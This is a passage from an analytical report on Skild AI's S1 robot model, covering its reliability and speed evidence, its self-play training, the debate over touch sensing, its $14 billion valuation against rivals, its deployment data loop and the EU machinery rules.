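Chen and colleagues conclude that skills "do not automatically compose into robust multi-step behavior". A robot also has to track its progress, start the next step at the right moment and correct its mistakes before they add up. Anthropic found a similar gap in 2026 when it gave language models low-level control of a robot arm. Newer models were better at reaching and grasping objects, but they completed the full task in at most 5.5% of attempts.

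Results from the middle of 2026 are already out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index and finds that progress sped up sharply between August and November. On five benchmarks tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the leading policy could do in at least four out of five attempts rose from a quarter in August to 43% in November. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now lead the index, ahead of every model designed for robots. But the best language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots.

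In August, a VLA was a natural choice for Skild's comparison. But by December, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) could cite results in which Astra had beaten the best VLAs at handling objects. A system like Astra, which takes written instructions, might do much better than 9% on Skild's unseen tasks, but nobody outside Skild can check because the tasks are private.

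Results for whole tasks are easy to report. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a November experiment in which a two-armed robot ran programs that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped develop. The robot attempted eight tasks 30 times each and succeeded in 92% of attempts. Readers can use those counts to calculate a margin of error of about three percentage points. The experiment tests a different ability from Skild's, since the model had helped prepare the programs beforehand, but its headline figure is much easier to interpret.

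Skild could get a comparable figure without releasing S1. *RoboDojo* lets a company run its model on its own servers while the organisers' robots perform the movements, and the model's weights can stay private unless the company wants a verified place on the public leaderboard. The benchmark normally gives tasks as written instructions, so the organisers would have to allow a video prompt, but they already have recordings of people doing every real-robot task by teleoperation.

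## Is it reliable and fast enough for paid work?

A video of a robot doing a job is weak evidence of how often it succeeds. Skild AI wrote in its September announcement that a clip from a robot with 10% accuracy can look exactly like one from a robot with 99%, because the makers can keep filming until an attempt works. A robot that succeeds one time in ten has about a 90% chance of producing at least one good clip in 22 attempts. Skild gives the example of cooking eggs, where its model took a week in 2025 to cook the first one, then two months to do it reliably with different eggs and in different setups.

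Speed is just as hard to judge from a clip, and Skild argues that it matters as much as accuracy. It describes a production line with ten stations, five run by robots and five by people. If every station takes one minute, the line finishes 60 units an hour. If one robot takes ten minutes, the line finishes six, and the other nine stations are idle most of the time. The factory could put ten robots at the slow station, but it would have to buy nine more. Skild concludes that a robot with 99.9% accuracy that works ten times too slowly is "not deployable".

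Speed matters less when nobody is waiting for the robot. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. They did not consider speed the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But even a robot that takes three times as long as a person does less in 20 hours than the person does in an eight-hour shift.

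### The Houston accuracy figures

The best public evidence of how S1 performs at a customer's site is one remark Gupta made to Crow about the Houston server factory. He said Skild's earlier model had needed three days of data collection to reach 95% accuracy, but with S1 Skild was "able to do it with three hours of data", and accuracy was now 98.9%.

Going from three days of data collection to three hours is an 8-fold reduction if Skild collected data for eight hours a day, and a 24-fold reduction if it worked around the clock. Three hours is still much more than one video. Skild AI wrote in March that the Houston task takes several minutes, so three hours could hold about 36 five-minute recordings. Gupta didn't explain how S1 used the data, but Skild most likely used it for post-training, as it had with the earlier model. The Houston result is therefore evidence that S1 needs less task data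 than its predecessor, but it doesn't test whether a single video is enough for factory work.

The quotation is also ambiguous. "Do it" probably refers to reaching 95%, in which case the 98.9% came later and may have taken more than three hours of data.

The difference between 95% and 98.9% matters a great deal on a production line. Suppose a robot completes one cycle a minute for eight hours, or 480 cycles. At 95% it fails 24 times a shift, and at 98.9% about five times. If a worker needs five minutes to sort out each failure, that takes two hours a shift at 95% and about 26 minutes at 98.9%. One worker could therefore look after at most four robots at the lower rate, or about 18 at the higher one.

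This assumes that "accuracy" means the share of cycles the robot completes, but Gupta did not define the term. The Houston job has 19 main actions, 16 of which are driving screws. If the figures instead refer to single actions, and the actions succeed or fail independently, far more cycles would contain a failure.

| Accuracy | Failed cycles per shift if it counts whole cycles | Failed cycles per shift if it counts single actions |
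|---|---|---|
| 95% | 24 | about 299 |
| 98.9% | about 5 | about 91 |

One cycle a minute is also faster than the real job. At five minutes a cycle, a robot that completes 98.9% of its cycles would fail about once in a 96-cycle shift.

The precision of the 98.9% figure also depends on the number of attempts. If it came from one failure in 90 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 94%, no better than the earlier model's. With 99 failures in 9,000 attempts, the margin of error would be only about 0.2 percentage points. Gupta gave neither the number of attempts nor the robot's cycle time. Without the cycle time, the figure doesn't meet the standard Skild set eight days earlier, when it wrote that accuracy has to be judged together with speed.

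The Rundown AI, a technology newsletter, recommends that a team considering S1 measure complete runs, human interventions and recoveries under its own working conditions. Factory managers would also want to know what kinds of failure occur, because dropping a screw and picking it up again delays the work by a few seconds, while driving one in at an angle could damage the part.

Other companies have published figures that are easier to interpret. According to Rivière and Denain, a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours at about 60% of human speed, without anyone intervening. Its success rate was 99.4%, or about five failures. DYNA's robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients over three months, and 99% met the quality standard. Folding towels is much simpler than assembling a server, but these figures include the length of the run and,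 for the napkins, the speed and the number of interventions.

Skild's competitor Generalist reports similar reliability. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) quotes the company saying that its GEN-1 model "crosses into production-level success rates". An accuracy of 98.9% would put Skild close to its rivals if the companies were all measuring the same thing.

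### Was S1 in production by the end of 2026?

Skild has not published evidence that S1 was doing regular production work by then. In late August, Pathak told Wessling that Skild would show "in the coming weeks" how S1 was already helping in production. In its September announcement, Skild mentioned only a pilot and work towards a deployment, and its next post, on 23 September, was about soccer. As of early December, Skild does not appear to have updated Gupta's estimate that S1 should be ready to install in 2027.

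The Houston line doesn't settle the matter. NVIDIA writes that the work there is "already in action on the factory floor", but it credits the Skild Brain, which could mean a model earlier than S1. Gupta's figures show that Skild has tested S1 on that job, but not which version was assembling servers day to day.

The statements are compatible if S1 was working only under the supervision of Skild's own engineers. A model can be useful at a customer's site this way long before the customer's staff can install and run it themselves. Rivière and Denain make a similar distinction in their ratings. On the public evidence, S1 was what they call a "pilot deployment", which works in the real world within a limited area or role. A "production deployment" must also have proved its economic value and met the field's standards for safety and quality.

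In an interview published the day before S1's release, Gupta told TNW that Skild's goal was to build a model that needs at most one example of a new task and is "very, very robust on day zero". He said the team was still working to reduce the amount of post-training.

### What post-training adds to a prompt

A video prompt shows S1 what to do, but the robot doesn't get better with practice because the weights stay fixed. If it tends to tilt its screwdriver at one corner of a part, it will probably still do so on the thousandth unit. An operator can record a better video, but that helps only if the original video caused the mistake.

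Post-training can correct such a habit by changing the model's weights. One method is to collect more recordings of the difficult moment, including recoveries from a bad start, and train the model to imitate them. Another is reinforcement learning, where the score can include time. Suppose a correctly fitted screw earns 100 points, minus one for each second it takes. Fitting it in 12 seconds earns 88 points and fitting it in 20 seconds earns 80, so training pushes the robot to work faster as well as more accurately.

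In its September announcement, Skild described a foundation model as "broadly capable, but perfect at nothing" and said it expected further training on data from working robots to supply "production-level speed and reliability" where a prompt can't. S1's launch post had emphasised that the model needed no post-training, but in its tests the model got only 66% of steps right on unseen tasks when prompted with one video. That is useful for trying out a new job but far too low for a production line.

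Skild also wants to use the specialised robots to improve the general model. A robot that can already reliably open one type of bottle learns little from opening another thousand, but a general model could learn from that robot and from others doing hundreds of different jobs. Skild compares the general model to a high-school student who could take doctorates in chemistry, physics and mathematics, then combine the knowledge from all three. If this works, each new deployment should need less task data than the last. The drop from three days to three hours in Houston fits that prediction, but Skild also changed its model and training methods in between, so the improvement may have little to do with customer data.

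Outside evidence supports combining broad pre-training with task-specific training. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute study that used 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials to compare a post-trained general model with models trained from scratch for single tasks. The general model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. Rivière and Denain also found that foundation models still needed task-specific data to perform their best on hard tasks.

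### Learning soccer through self-play

Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* describes a form of post-training in which a model improves by competing with itself. The company argues that a model trained on human data is "capped at human capability", since it can only learn what people have shown it. Practice can take a model past that limit. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go entirely by playing itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

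Skild's model played soccer in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator against recent versions of itself, and its only objective was to score. As it improved, so did its opponents, which kept the game difficult. In the first few simulated months it could barely walk. Later it learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle, though it wasn't rewarded separately for any of these. After more than 140 simulated years of play, Skild transferred the model to a real humanoid, which played against people and other robots.

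People contributed more to this training than the description of self-play suggests. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026), the model first practised dribbling and kicking in drills, each with its own reward and a human example to follow, and then started playing with goals as the only reward. DeepMind had already used reinforcement learning in 2024 to train small humanoids to play one-on-one soccer, so the newer part of Skild's work is applying self-play to a robot foundation model.

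The 140 years are the combined length of many simulated matches. If 4,000 matches ran at once at normal speed, that much play would take about 13 days. Humanoids Daily notes that Skild has not disclosed the number of matches, the elapsed time or the computing power, and has left the details of the transfer to a real robot for a later post.

Soccer also provides little evidence about S1's pre-training. Pathak had told Wessling a few weeks earlier that Skild had not yet had time to scale S1 to humanoids. The soccer model could barely walk at first, so it seems to have started with little ability to control a humanoid. Skild could show how much S1 contributed by training a second model from scratch on the same drills and matches, but it has published no such comparison.

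The result matters more for walking robots than for assembly, partly for a reason Pathak gave at a 2025 conference. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) reports that he showed a video of a robot skipping down a sidewalk and pointed out that it wasn't interacting with anything except the ground. Picking up a bottle is harder because it requires constant visual correction. Soccer lies between the two. The robot has to respond to a ball and an opponent, but its kick can be a few centimetres off and still score, whereas a screw that far off would miss the hole.

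Factory work also has no opponent to make the task gradually harder. Engineers would have to do that themselves, perhaps by moving the parts further from their usual positions or shortening the time allowed. Reinforcement learning could still help, because a simulator can check whether a screw is in place and how long it took. Skild says it is extending self-play to everyday tasks and suggests it could be used in virtual factories and homes, but it has not published results for any commercial job.

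### Which jobs can robots already do?

Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks in February 2026, six months before S1. They considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer (the ability to cope with new objects and places).

| Rating | Industry | Home | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking varied items in a warehouse | None | Underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | None | None | Delivering food, transporting a person through a building |
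| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | None |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects | Watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out trash | None |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | None |

Navigation scored best because it requires less precision. A robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Warehouse picking works because companies can design the warehouse around the robot. Roboticists interviewed for the assessment put the reliability of picking above 99%, possibly at 99.9%.

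These ratings suggest that Skild's customers are buying products of very different maturity. Inspection and delivery robots do the kind of work that already pays. Assembling servers and wire harnesses is closer to the two cable and insertion tasks, which robots in the lab could do only with serious limits. Rivière and Denain's examples included a Skild robot that put wireless earphones into their charging case. It corrected misaligned attempts but seemed at least three times slower than a person, though the video's changing playback speed made this difficult to estimate. Skild had not shown the robot working with other objects or in other places.

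The assessment identifies transfer as the main bottleneck, which S1 directly tries to remove. The cooking task required a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. No robot had attempted the second part. Six months later, S1 cooked pancakes after one video, without having trained on that task. This doesn't meet the full requirement, because Skild hasn't shown S1 making a range of dishes or published how often it finishes one unaided. But it does make the lowest rating for cooking probably out of date, and robot models in general have improved quickly since the summer.

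Transfer matters less in a factory that makes one product for years. Rivière and Denain accept that some factories and warehouses can do without it because they can keep their surroundings stable. Transfer, S1's main strength, is therefore most valuable where the work changes often, as it does in Houston with every new generation of server. A factory with a stable product would have more reason to choose the fastest and most reliable robot.

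### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, doubts that recordings of people can teach a robot to use its hands well. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that when machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, engineers already knew how to record the right information and prepare it for a computer. Speech recognition, for instance, built on decades of telephone research into which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record touch, store it and play it back.

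He then argues that touch is essential to dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. A camera would have recorded her finger movements both times, but not the sensations that made the first attempt easy. Brooks concludes that companies training robots on video alone are collecting the wrong data.

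The woman in the experiment did light the match, so losing touch in her fingertips made her slow and unreliable but didn't make the task impossible. She could also still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, which a robot with only cameras can't do. But a robot that is slow and unreliable may still be unsuitable for a production line.

Brooks directs his criticism at Figure and Tesla, which build humanoids and had announced plans to train them on video. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who expect humanoids to replace such machines. But *The Physical AI Gamble*, a March 2026 newsletter article, points out that his argument also applies to Skild. The article adds that Brooks has seen a promising factory robot fail commercially. His earlier company, Rethink Robotics, made arms that were safe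 to work beside but less precise than ordinary industrial robots, and it closed in 2018 after sales declined.

The strongest evidence against Brooks comes from a challenge of 15 household tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed in September 2025. Holson thought the tasks would require advances beyond cameras and simple grippers, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 within about three months, without any force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. He explained that a wrist camera can reveal force indirectly. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread flattening.

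Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in only about 52% of attempts on average, according to Rivière and Denain, so completing a task once doesn't show that a robot is reliable. The robot that unlocked a door with a key was about five times slower than a person. Holson considers reliability and safety the biggest remaining obstacles, and warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make a robot fail. He now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15.

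Some companies report better results from factories. According to Rivière and Denain, the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability. The connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag and are notoriously hard for robots to handle. Brooks had predicted that profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. CATL hasn't shown that its robots are profitable, but if its figures are right, his timetable looks too pessimistic for narrow factory jobs.

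Skild partly agrees with Brooks. Gupta makes a similar point with his comparison to watching Roger Federer, and S1's training did not rely on video alone. At work, S1 takes its task from a video, but it doesn't have to learn how hard to grip from that video. The pancake flip suggests that it can combine the movements it sees with physical skills it learned earlier. However, a tightly fitting connector may not tolerate the small errors in force that a pancake does.

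Pathak's own research comes closer to Brooks's position. *FACTR 2* argues that subtle contact is hard to judge reliably from vision alone. Its method estimates force from a robot arm's motors, and needs ten minutes of recorded movement and one minute of training. It works on a $2,500 arm with no force sensors. Adding them can cost more than the arm itself. Policies trained with these estimates made over 17% more progress on tasks than earlier policies that also used force.

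The same estimates let a person operating the robot feel resistance when it touches something. This is a basic way to record and play back touch, which Brooks considers missing. But the method measures only the turning force at each joint of the arm, so it can't detect a cable starting to slip between two fingers, which human fingertips sense through tiny vibrations.

NVIDIA writes that the Houston assembly work needs "contact-aware control", so Skild evidently has to handle force there somehow. Skild has not disclosed whether S1 receives force readings while it works or relies on its cameras.

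## What does a valuation of $14 billion assume?

In January 2026 investors valued Skild at more than $14 billion, about 467 times its reported 2025 revenue of $30 million and 140 times the $100 million run rate it announced in September. If the $14 billion includes the $1.4 billion they invested, as headline valuations usually do, they valued the company before the investment at about $12.6 billion, or 126 times the September run rate. By any of these ratios, most of the price is for revenue that Skild does not have yet.

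Suppose that Skild grows up and the market values it at ten times its yearly revenue. The multiple is only an illustration, and it would be a high one for a company with thin margins: at a gross margin of 25%, ten times revenue is 40 times gross profit. To be worth $14 billion on that basis, Skild would need revenue of $1.4 billion a year, fourteen times the September run rate. At a yearly growth rate *g*, the number of years this takes is

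t = ln(14) / ln(1 + g)

| Yearly growth | Years to reach $1.4 billion |
|---|---|
| 26% | 11.5 |
| 50% | 6.5 |
| 100% | 3.8 |
| 200% | 2.4 |

The 26% in the top row is based on a forecast by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He expects the company's "physical AI" business, which covers robots, cars and drones, to grow tenfold within a decade, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that relays figures from the Wall Street Journal. Tenfold growth in ten years is about 26% a year, and Skild would have to grow much faster than that.

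Sales of $1.4 billion would only give the January investors their money back. For them to earn 25% a year, Skild must be worth about $34 billion after four years, which at ten times revenue means sales of $3.4 billion. Sales would have to grow by about 142% every year, and by more if the company issued new shares in the meantime.

At today's average revenue per robot, Skild would need between 4,200 and 12,600 robots to earn $1.4 billion a year. But that average probably includes hardware and set-up work. If Skild earned $20,000 a year from each robot for software alone, it would need 70,000. The robot makers that have agreed to build its software into their robots have sold hundreds of thousands of machines, so 70,000 isn't absurd, but Skild had only hundreds of robots running in September.

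Investors don't need to believe that any of this is likely, so the valuation is better read as a bet than as a forecast. A one-in-five chance that the company will be worth $70 billion has an expected value of $14 billion, even if the company would otherwise be worth nothing.

### What investors pay for Skild's rivals

Skild does not appear to have raised money or received a new valuation since its September announcement. In late October, Dina (2026) still gave Skild's January valuation in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*. Valuations elsewhere in the field have risen since then.

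| Company | What it sells | Valuation | Revenue | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | Software for other makers' robots, plus Fetch warehouse robots | More than $14 billion (January 2026) | $100 million run rate (September 2026) | More than 60 |
| Physical Intelligence | Software for other makers' robots | $11.5 billion (earlier in 2026); about $20 billion in talks (October 2026) | None yet (October 2026) | Undisclosed |
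| FieldAI | Software for other makers' robots | $10 billion, round not closed (October 2026) | More than $135 million, including contracts (October 2026) | More than 30 |
| Generalist AI | Robot foundation models | $2 billion (June 2026) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Figure | Humanoids and the software that runs them | $39 billion (September 2025) | Undisclosed | BMW and UPS named |
| Humanoid | Humanoid robots for factories | $1.35 billion (July 2026) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
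| NVIDIA's physical AI business | Chips and computers for robots, cars and drones | Part of NVIDIA | About $10 billion a year (August 2026) | Robot and car makers |

The figures for Generalist and Humanoid come from *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) and *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

FieldAI is the closest match to Skild. It was founded in the same year, makes no machines, and sells to construction firms, data centre operators and defence companies. *Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has signed preliminary terms at a $10 billion valuation, five times its valuation just over a year earlier. The new valuation is 74 times its published figure of $135 million, which makes FieldAI look about half as expensive as Skild. However, as Stanciuc notes, the $135 million includes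 customer contracts as well as revenue, so Skild's run rate is the stricter measure. If half of the $135 million came from contracts that have not yet produced revenue, FieldAI's valuation would be 148 times revenue, slightly above Skild's multiple.

Current sales matter little to these valuations. People familiar with Physical Intelligence's fundraising told Bloomberg that it had no revenue, yet it was discussing a valuation well above Skild's. Figure's valuation also depends on future business. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* ("$39 billion: the triple bubble of Figure") (周, 2026), which retells a Forbes investigation, reports that a central argument for the valuation was two fleets, for BMW and UPS, that Figure had not yet deployed. During the 2025 pilot at BMW, one Figure robot worked while another was on site to take over when the first needed charging. BMW did confirm that Figure's robots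 moved about 90,000 parts.

Skild is cheap by these standards, since it has paying customers and an announced run rate. But a comparison with rivals can only show that Skild's price is normal for its field, and the whole field may be overpriced. The prices also aren't fully independent, because NVIDIA has invested in Skild, FieldAI and Figure, and Jeff Bezos has backed both Skild and Physical Intelligence. In October, NVIDIA was in talks to invest another $1 billion in Figure, according to The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026).

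NVIDIA may be Skild's most important rival, because it gives away what Skild sells. Developers can download and modify its GR00T robot models for free, and NVIDIA makes its money from the chips and computers that run them. Its physical AI sales are about a hundred times Skild's run rate but only about 3% of its total revenue. In the quarter that NVIDIA reported in November, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, and edge computing (chips that work inside devices) brought in the other $8.2 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). NVIDIA is large enough to keep its robot models free for as long as they help to sell chips.

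In August, Parekh writes, LG Electronics announced a humanoid built on NVIDIA's free robot model, even though the LG group has invested in Skild and LG CNS is Skild's partner. For Skild to reach $1.4 billion in revenue, its software has to stay enough better than the free alternative that customers will pay for it.

### Selling software for any robot, or building the robot too

A company that sells only software avoids the cost of designing, making and stocking machines. It can also run its model on existing robots and collect data from many kinds of robot at once. TNW lists arms, mobile bases, forklifts and humanoids among the machines Skild's model can run on. If humanoids prove unsuitable for factories, Skild can still sell software for arms.

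This freedom makes Skild dependent on other companies. Gupta told TNW that humanoid hardware is not ready for deployment, and a software company can do little about that except wait. Skild can't add a sensor to a gripper when its model needs one. It may also have to split what the customer pays with the robot's maker, which can switch to another model.

Figure builds both the robot and the model, so its engineers can change a hand and its control software together, and the company keeps the full sale price. It had recently finished its 1,000th robot when Parekh wrote in August. But its model learns mostly from one kind of body, and a flaw in that body delays the rest of the company's work.

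Building robots takes more capital than selling software, but developing the model is also expensive. The cloud company Nscale agreed in September to commit an initial $3.5 billion of computing resources to Figure, according to Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion* (2026). That is more than Skild has raised in total. The deal covers the development of both Figure's AI models and its robots. Skild sells software, so it does not need factories, but it still has to pay for the computing to train its model.

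Many companies fall between these two models. Humanoid has contracted Bosch to build its wheeled robots, and Skild has sold its own hardware since buying Fetch. Chinese makers such as Unitree and AgiBot focus on hardware. China ships 97% of the world's humanoids, according to a count Parekh cites, and many of its makers build on NVIDIA's technology. Cheap robot bodies from many makers would help Skild if those makers wanted its software, and would help NVIDIA if they were satisfied with GR00T.

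The software companies also disagree about who should do the work at the customer's site. On 13 October Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers, who can upload data, fit the models to their tasks and run them on their own robots. The company argued in its launch post that construction, surgery and warehouse automation "each requires an entire company". On this view, a model developer should supply the model and leave the applications to others. Skild takes part in the applications, which is slower and costs more. It justifies this with an argument about data, and much of the valuation depends on whether that argument is right.

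### The deployment loop

The argument is that each deployment makes the next one cheaper. "Whoever has the deployment advantage will also get the data advantage", Gupta told TNW. Skild AI described the mechanism in its September announcement, as a loop:

1. Skild starts with a general model, trained on many robots and tasks, and installs it at customers' sites.
2. At each site the model adapts to one job, through a video prompt or further training on data from the site, and becomes a specialist.
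3. Skild collects the data from all the specialists and trains the general model on it.
4. The improved general model goes to the next customer, where it should need less extra training than the last one did.

One specialist model might fit connectors in a car-parts factory while another opens packets in a kitchen, and each can do its job without the other's data. A general model trained on both sets of data might learn something common to the two jobs, such as how to loosen a grip when an object jams. It might then need fewer examples when the next customer wants a robot to load a test machine.

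A network that trains further on one job tends to get worse at others, which Skild compares to a specialist in AI forgetting school chemistry. If Skild sent the connector specialist to the next customer, its kitchen skills would be weaker. To avoid this, Skild uses everyone's data to train the general model.

Skild calls the loop "physical RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. AI researchers normally use that term for an AI system that helps design or program a better version of itself, which is then better at designing the next one.

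In Skild's loop, a better model wins more customers, whose robots record more data, which improves the model. Skild's engineers, not the model, do the research. They choose the data, decide how to train on it and judge whether the new version is good enough. A robot that gets better at fitting connectors does not get better at designing neural networks. Skild's other name for the loop, a "deployment data flywheel", is more accurate.

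Skild's loop would also run much more slowly, because it depends on contracts, deliveries and installation at each site. Software that improves software can go through many versions in the time it takes to install one robot. Self-play in simulation, which Skild used for soccer, comes closer to the usual meaning because the model creates its own training experience, but people still designed the drills and rewards.

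### Does data from one job help with the next?

Some people consider deployment data too narrow because a robot in a factory does the same thing all day. Skild accepts that they are "partly right".

Rough arithmetic shows that Skild's customers could supply many hours of data but little variety. If Skild had 500 robots and each worked 4,000 hours a year, they would record two million hours annually. Pathak has said that Skild already has "millions of hours" of data, so customers could supply a comparable amount within a year or so. But if the 60 customers each used the robots for three tasks, the data would cover only 180 tasks, with about 11,000 hours of nearly identical movement for each. A few thousand people wearing head-mounted cameras would cover far more kinds of task in much less time.

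The useful hours are probably the ones when something goes wrong. A robot that fails in 1.1% of its cycles, as Gupta's Houston figure may imply, produces about 44 hours of failed cycles in a 4,000-hour year. Those hours show real factory faults, which are hard to stage or simulate. But a robot produces fewer of them as it improves, so the best specialists contribute the least new information.

Skild replies that data a specialist model has already learned from can still teach a general model something new. A few hundred openings of one bottle cap, mixed with recordings from other jobs, could teach it about twisting, gripping and slipping. This is reasonable, and if it is right, Skild's sales team should look for many different jobs, because their variety matters much more to the model than the number of robots. A customer that orders 1,000 robots for one task would add a lot of revenue but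 improve the model very little.

Published experiments support parts of the argument. The benefit of more data from real robots is fairly well established. In January 2026 Robbyant, a robotics company owned by the Chinese group Ant, published LingBot-VLA, a model trained on about 20,000 hours of recordings from nine types of two-armed robot. As the researchers increased the data from 3,000 hours to the full 20,000, success on new jobs kept rising, with no sign of levelling off. Skild ran its own tests with up to 100,000 hours and found large gains on familiar tasks.

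LingBot-VLA also shows that success rates remain low despite such gains. Researchers pre-trained it on 20,000 hours of data, then post-trained it on 130 demonstrations per task and tested it on 100 tasks with each of three robots. The best version succeeded in about 17% of attempts, compared with 13% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. So even after extensive pre-training, each new task still required its own data, and the robot usually failed. People had recorded the pre-training data by teleoperating robots specifically for training, so they could choose what to record. A company that learns from its customers' robots has less control over what it records.

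There is also good evidence that a robot can improve at a job by doing it. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that learns from its own attempts and from people who take over when it goes wrong. On some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso, the robot finished more than twice as much work in a given time, and its failure rate fell by about half. These results support the second step of Skild's loop, in which a general model becomes a good specialist.

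The valuation depends on using data from many specialists to improve the general model, and neither experiment tests that step. Skild could test it by training two copies of its general model, one with customers' data and one without, and measuring how many hours of new data each needs to reach 95% on a job that neither has done. It hasn't published such a test, and the Houston result doesn't isolate the effect of customers' data.

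Even if the loop works, it may not give Skild an advantage over its competitors. FieldAI makes the same argument about its own deployments, according to Cen, an analyst at Contrary Research, and it works on construction and energy sites where Skild would have trouble getting data. Figure instead plans to buy data, spending a billion dollars in a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores, according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026). It reported a sixfold increase in its robots' success at chores after about a month, though a gain that large is much easier from a low starting point. Still, if a rival can get the same improvement by paying for videos, Skild's 60 customers are worth little more than the fees they pay.

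Bought video won't show how a particular gripper fails on a particular part. Most likely, deployment data will be most useful for the final gains in reliability, where Skild says most of the effort goes, and bought or simulated data will do more to widen the range of tasks. If so, deployment data would make Skild's second connector-fitting customer much cheaper to serve than the first, but would help less with its first customer in a new industry.

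### Costs that more data won't remove

Skild's announcement lists questions that a robotics company understands only once it is at the customer's site: who installs the robot, connects it to the rest of the line, repairs it and updates it when the process changes. It gives no costs for this work. Those costs matter to the valuation because better data reduces only part of what a deployment costs.

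Write the cost of a deployment as

C = F + D/k

where D is the cost of collecting data and training for the job, k is the factor by which a better model reduces it, and F is everything else. Suppose a deployment costs $200,000, of which $60,000 is for data and training. If the model improves so much that it needs a tenth of the data, that part falls to $6,000 and the total to $146,000, a saving of 27%. If it needs no data at all, the total is still $140,000. The Houston result, a reduction of 8 to 24 times in collection time, would therefore save a lot of money only where data was a large part of the bill to begin with.

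Much of F is physical work. Someone has to bolt the arm down, run power to it, fit a gripper that suits the parts, and connect the robot to the conveyor and the safety stop. Motors and cables wear out however good the model is. These costs don't fall when a robot elsewhere learns a new task.

A better model reduces some support costs. A robot that fails less often needs fewer visits and less supervision, and if an operator can record a new video when the process changes, Skild doesn't have to send an engineer. These savings recur every year, so over a long contract they could be worth more than the saving on installation.

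Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to data. The tenth identical robot in a factory is cheaper to install than the first because the engineers already have the drawings and know where the problems are. Ordinary automation companies get the same savings, and investors don't value them at 140 times revenue. If Skild reports that its deployments are getting cheaper, it will need to separate new jobs from repeat orders to show that the model is responsible.

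The fixed costs take a larger share of revenue as the price per robot falls. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and can install 20 robots a year, or $10,000 per robot. That is 5% of the first year's revenue if each robot brings in $200,000 a year, but half if it brings in the $20,000 used above for software alone. Adding 25,000 robots in a year would require 1,250 engineers, who would cost $250 million.

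The agreements with ABB and Universal Robots offer a way around this. If the robots come with Skild's software, the manufacturers' dealers and installers can do the physical work, and Skild can grow without hiring an engineer for every 20 machines. The manufacturers will expect a share of the revenue. The more of the work they do, the less Skild will learn about installation and repair, which it says a company can only learn by being there. Skild will also need the manufacturers and their customers to agree to share the data with it.

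## What will European law require of a robot that takes on new tasks after it is sold?

From 20 January 2027, a company that puts a new robot on the market in the European Union will have to assess the risks of every use it can reasonably foresee, including tasks the buyer chooses later. It will need an outside assessor for the robot's learning software only if that software protects people and has what lawmakers call "self-evolving behaviour". S1 would probably not need one if it only carried out the robot's tasks and a separate system protected people.

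These rules come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive that left gaps on AI and connected machines. Unlike the directive, which worked through national laws, the regulation applies directly in every member state. Manufacturers' associations asked for more time, including at least two extra years before the outside assessment of machine learning begins, but the amendments adopted by the EU in July 2026 did not change the starting date. Products already on the EU market by that date can stay on sale.

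TNW noted that Skild had not said whether it sells in Europe. The regulation could affect Skild either way, because Universal Robots, a Danish company, has agreed to build the Skild Brain into its products.

### Who counts as the manufacturer?

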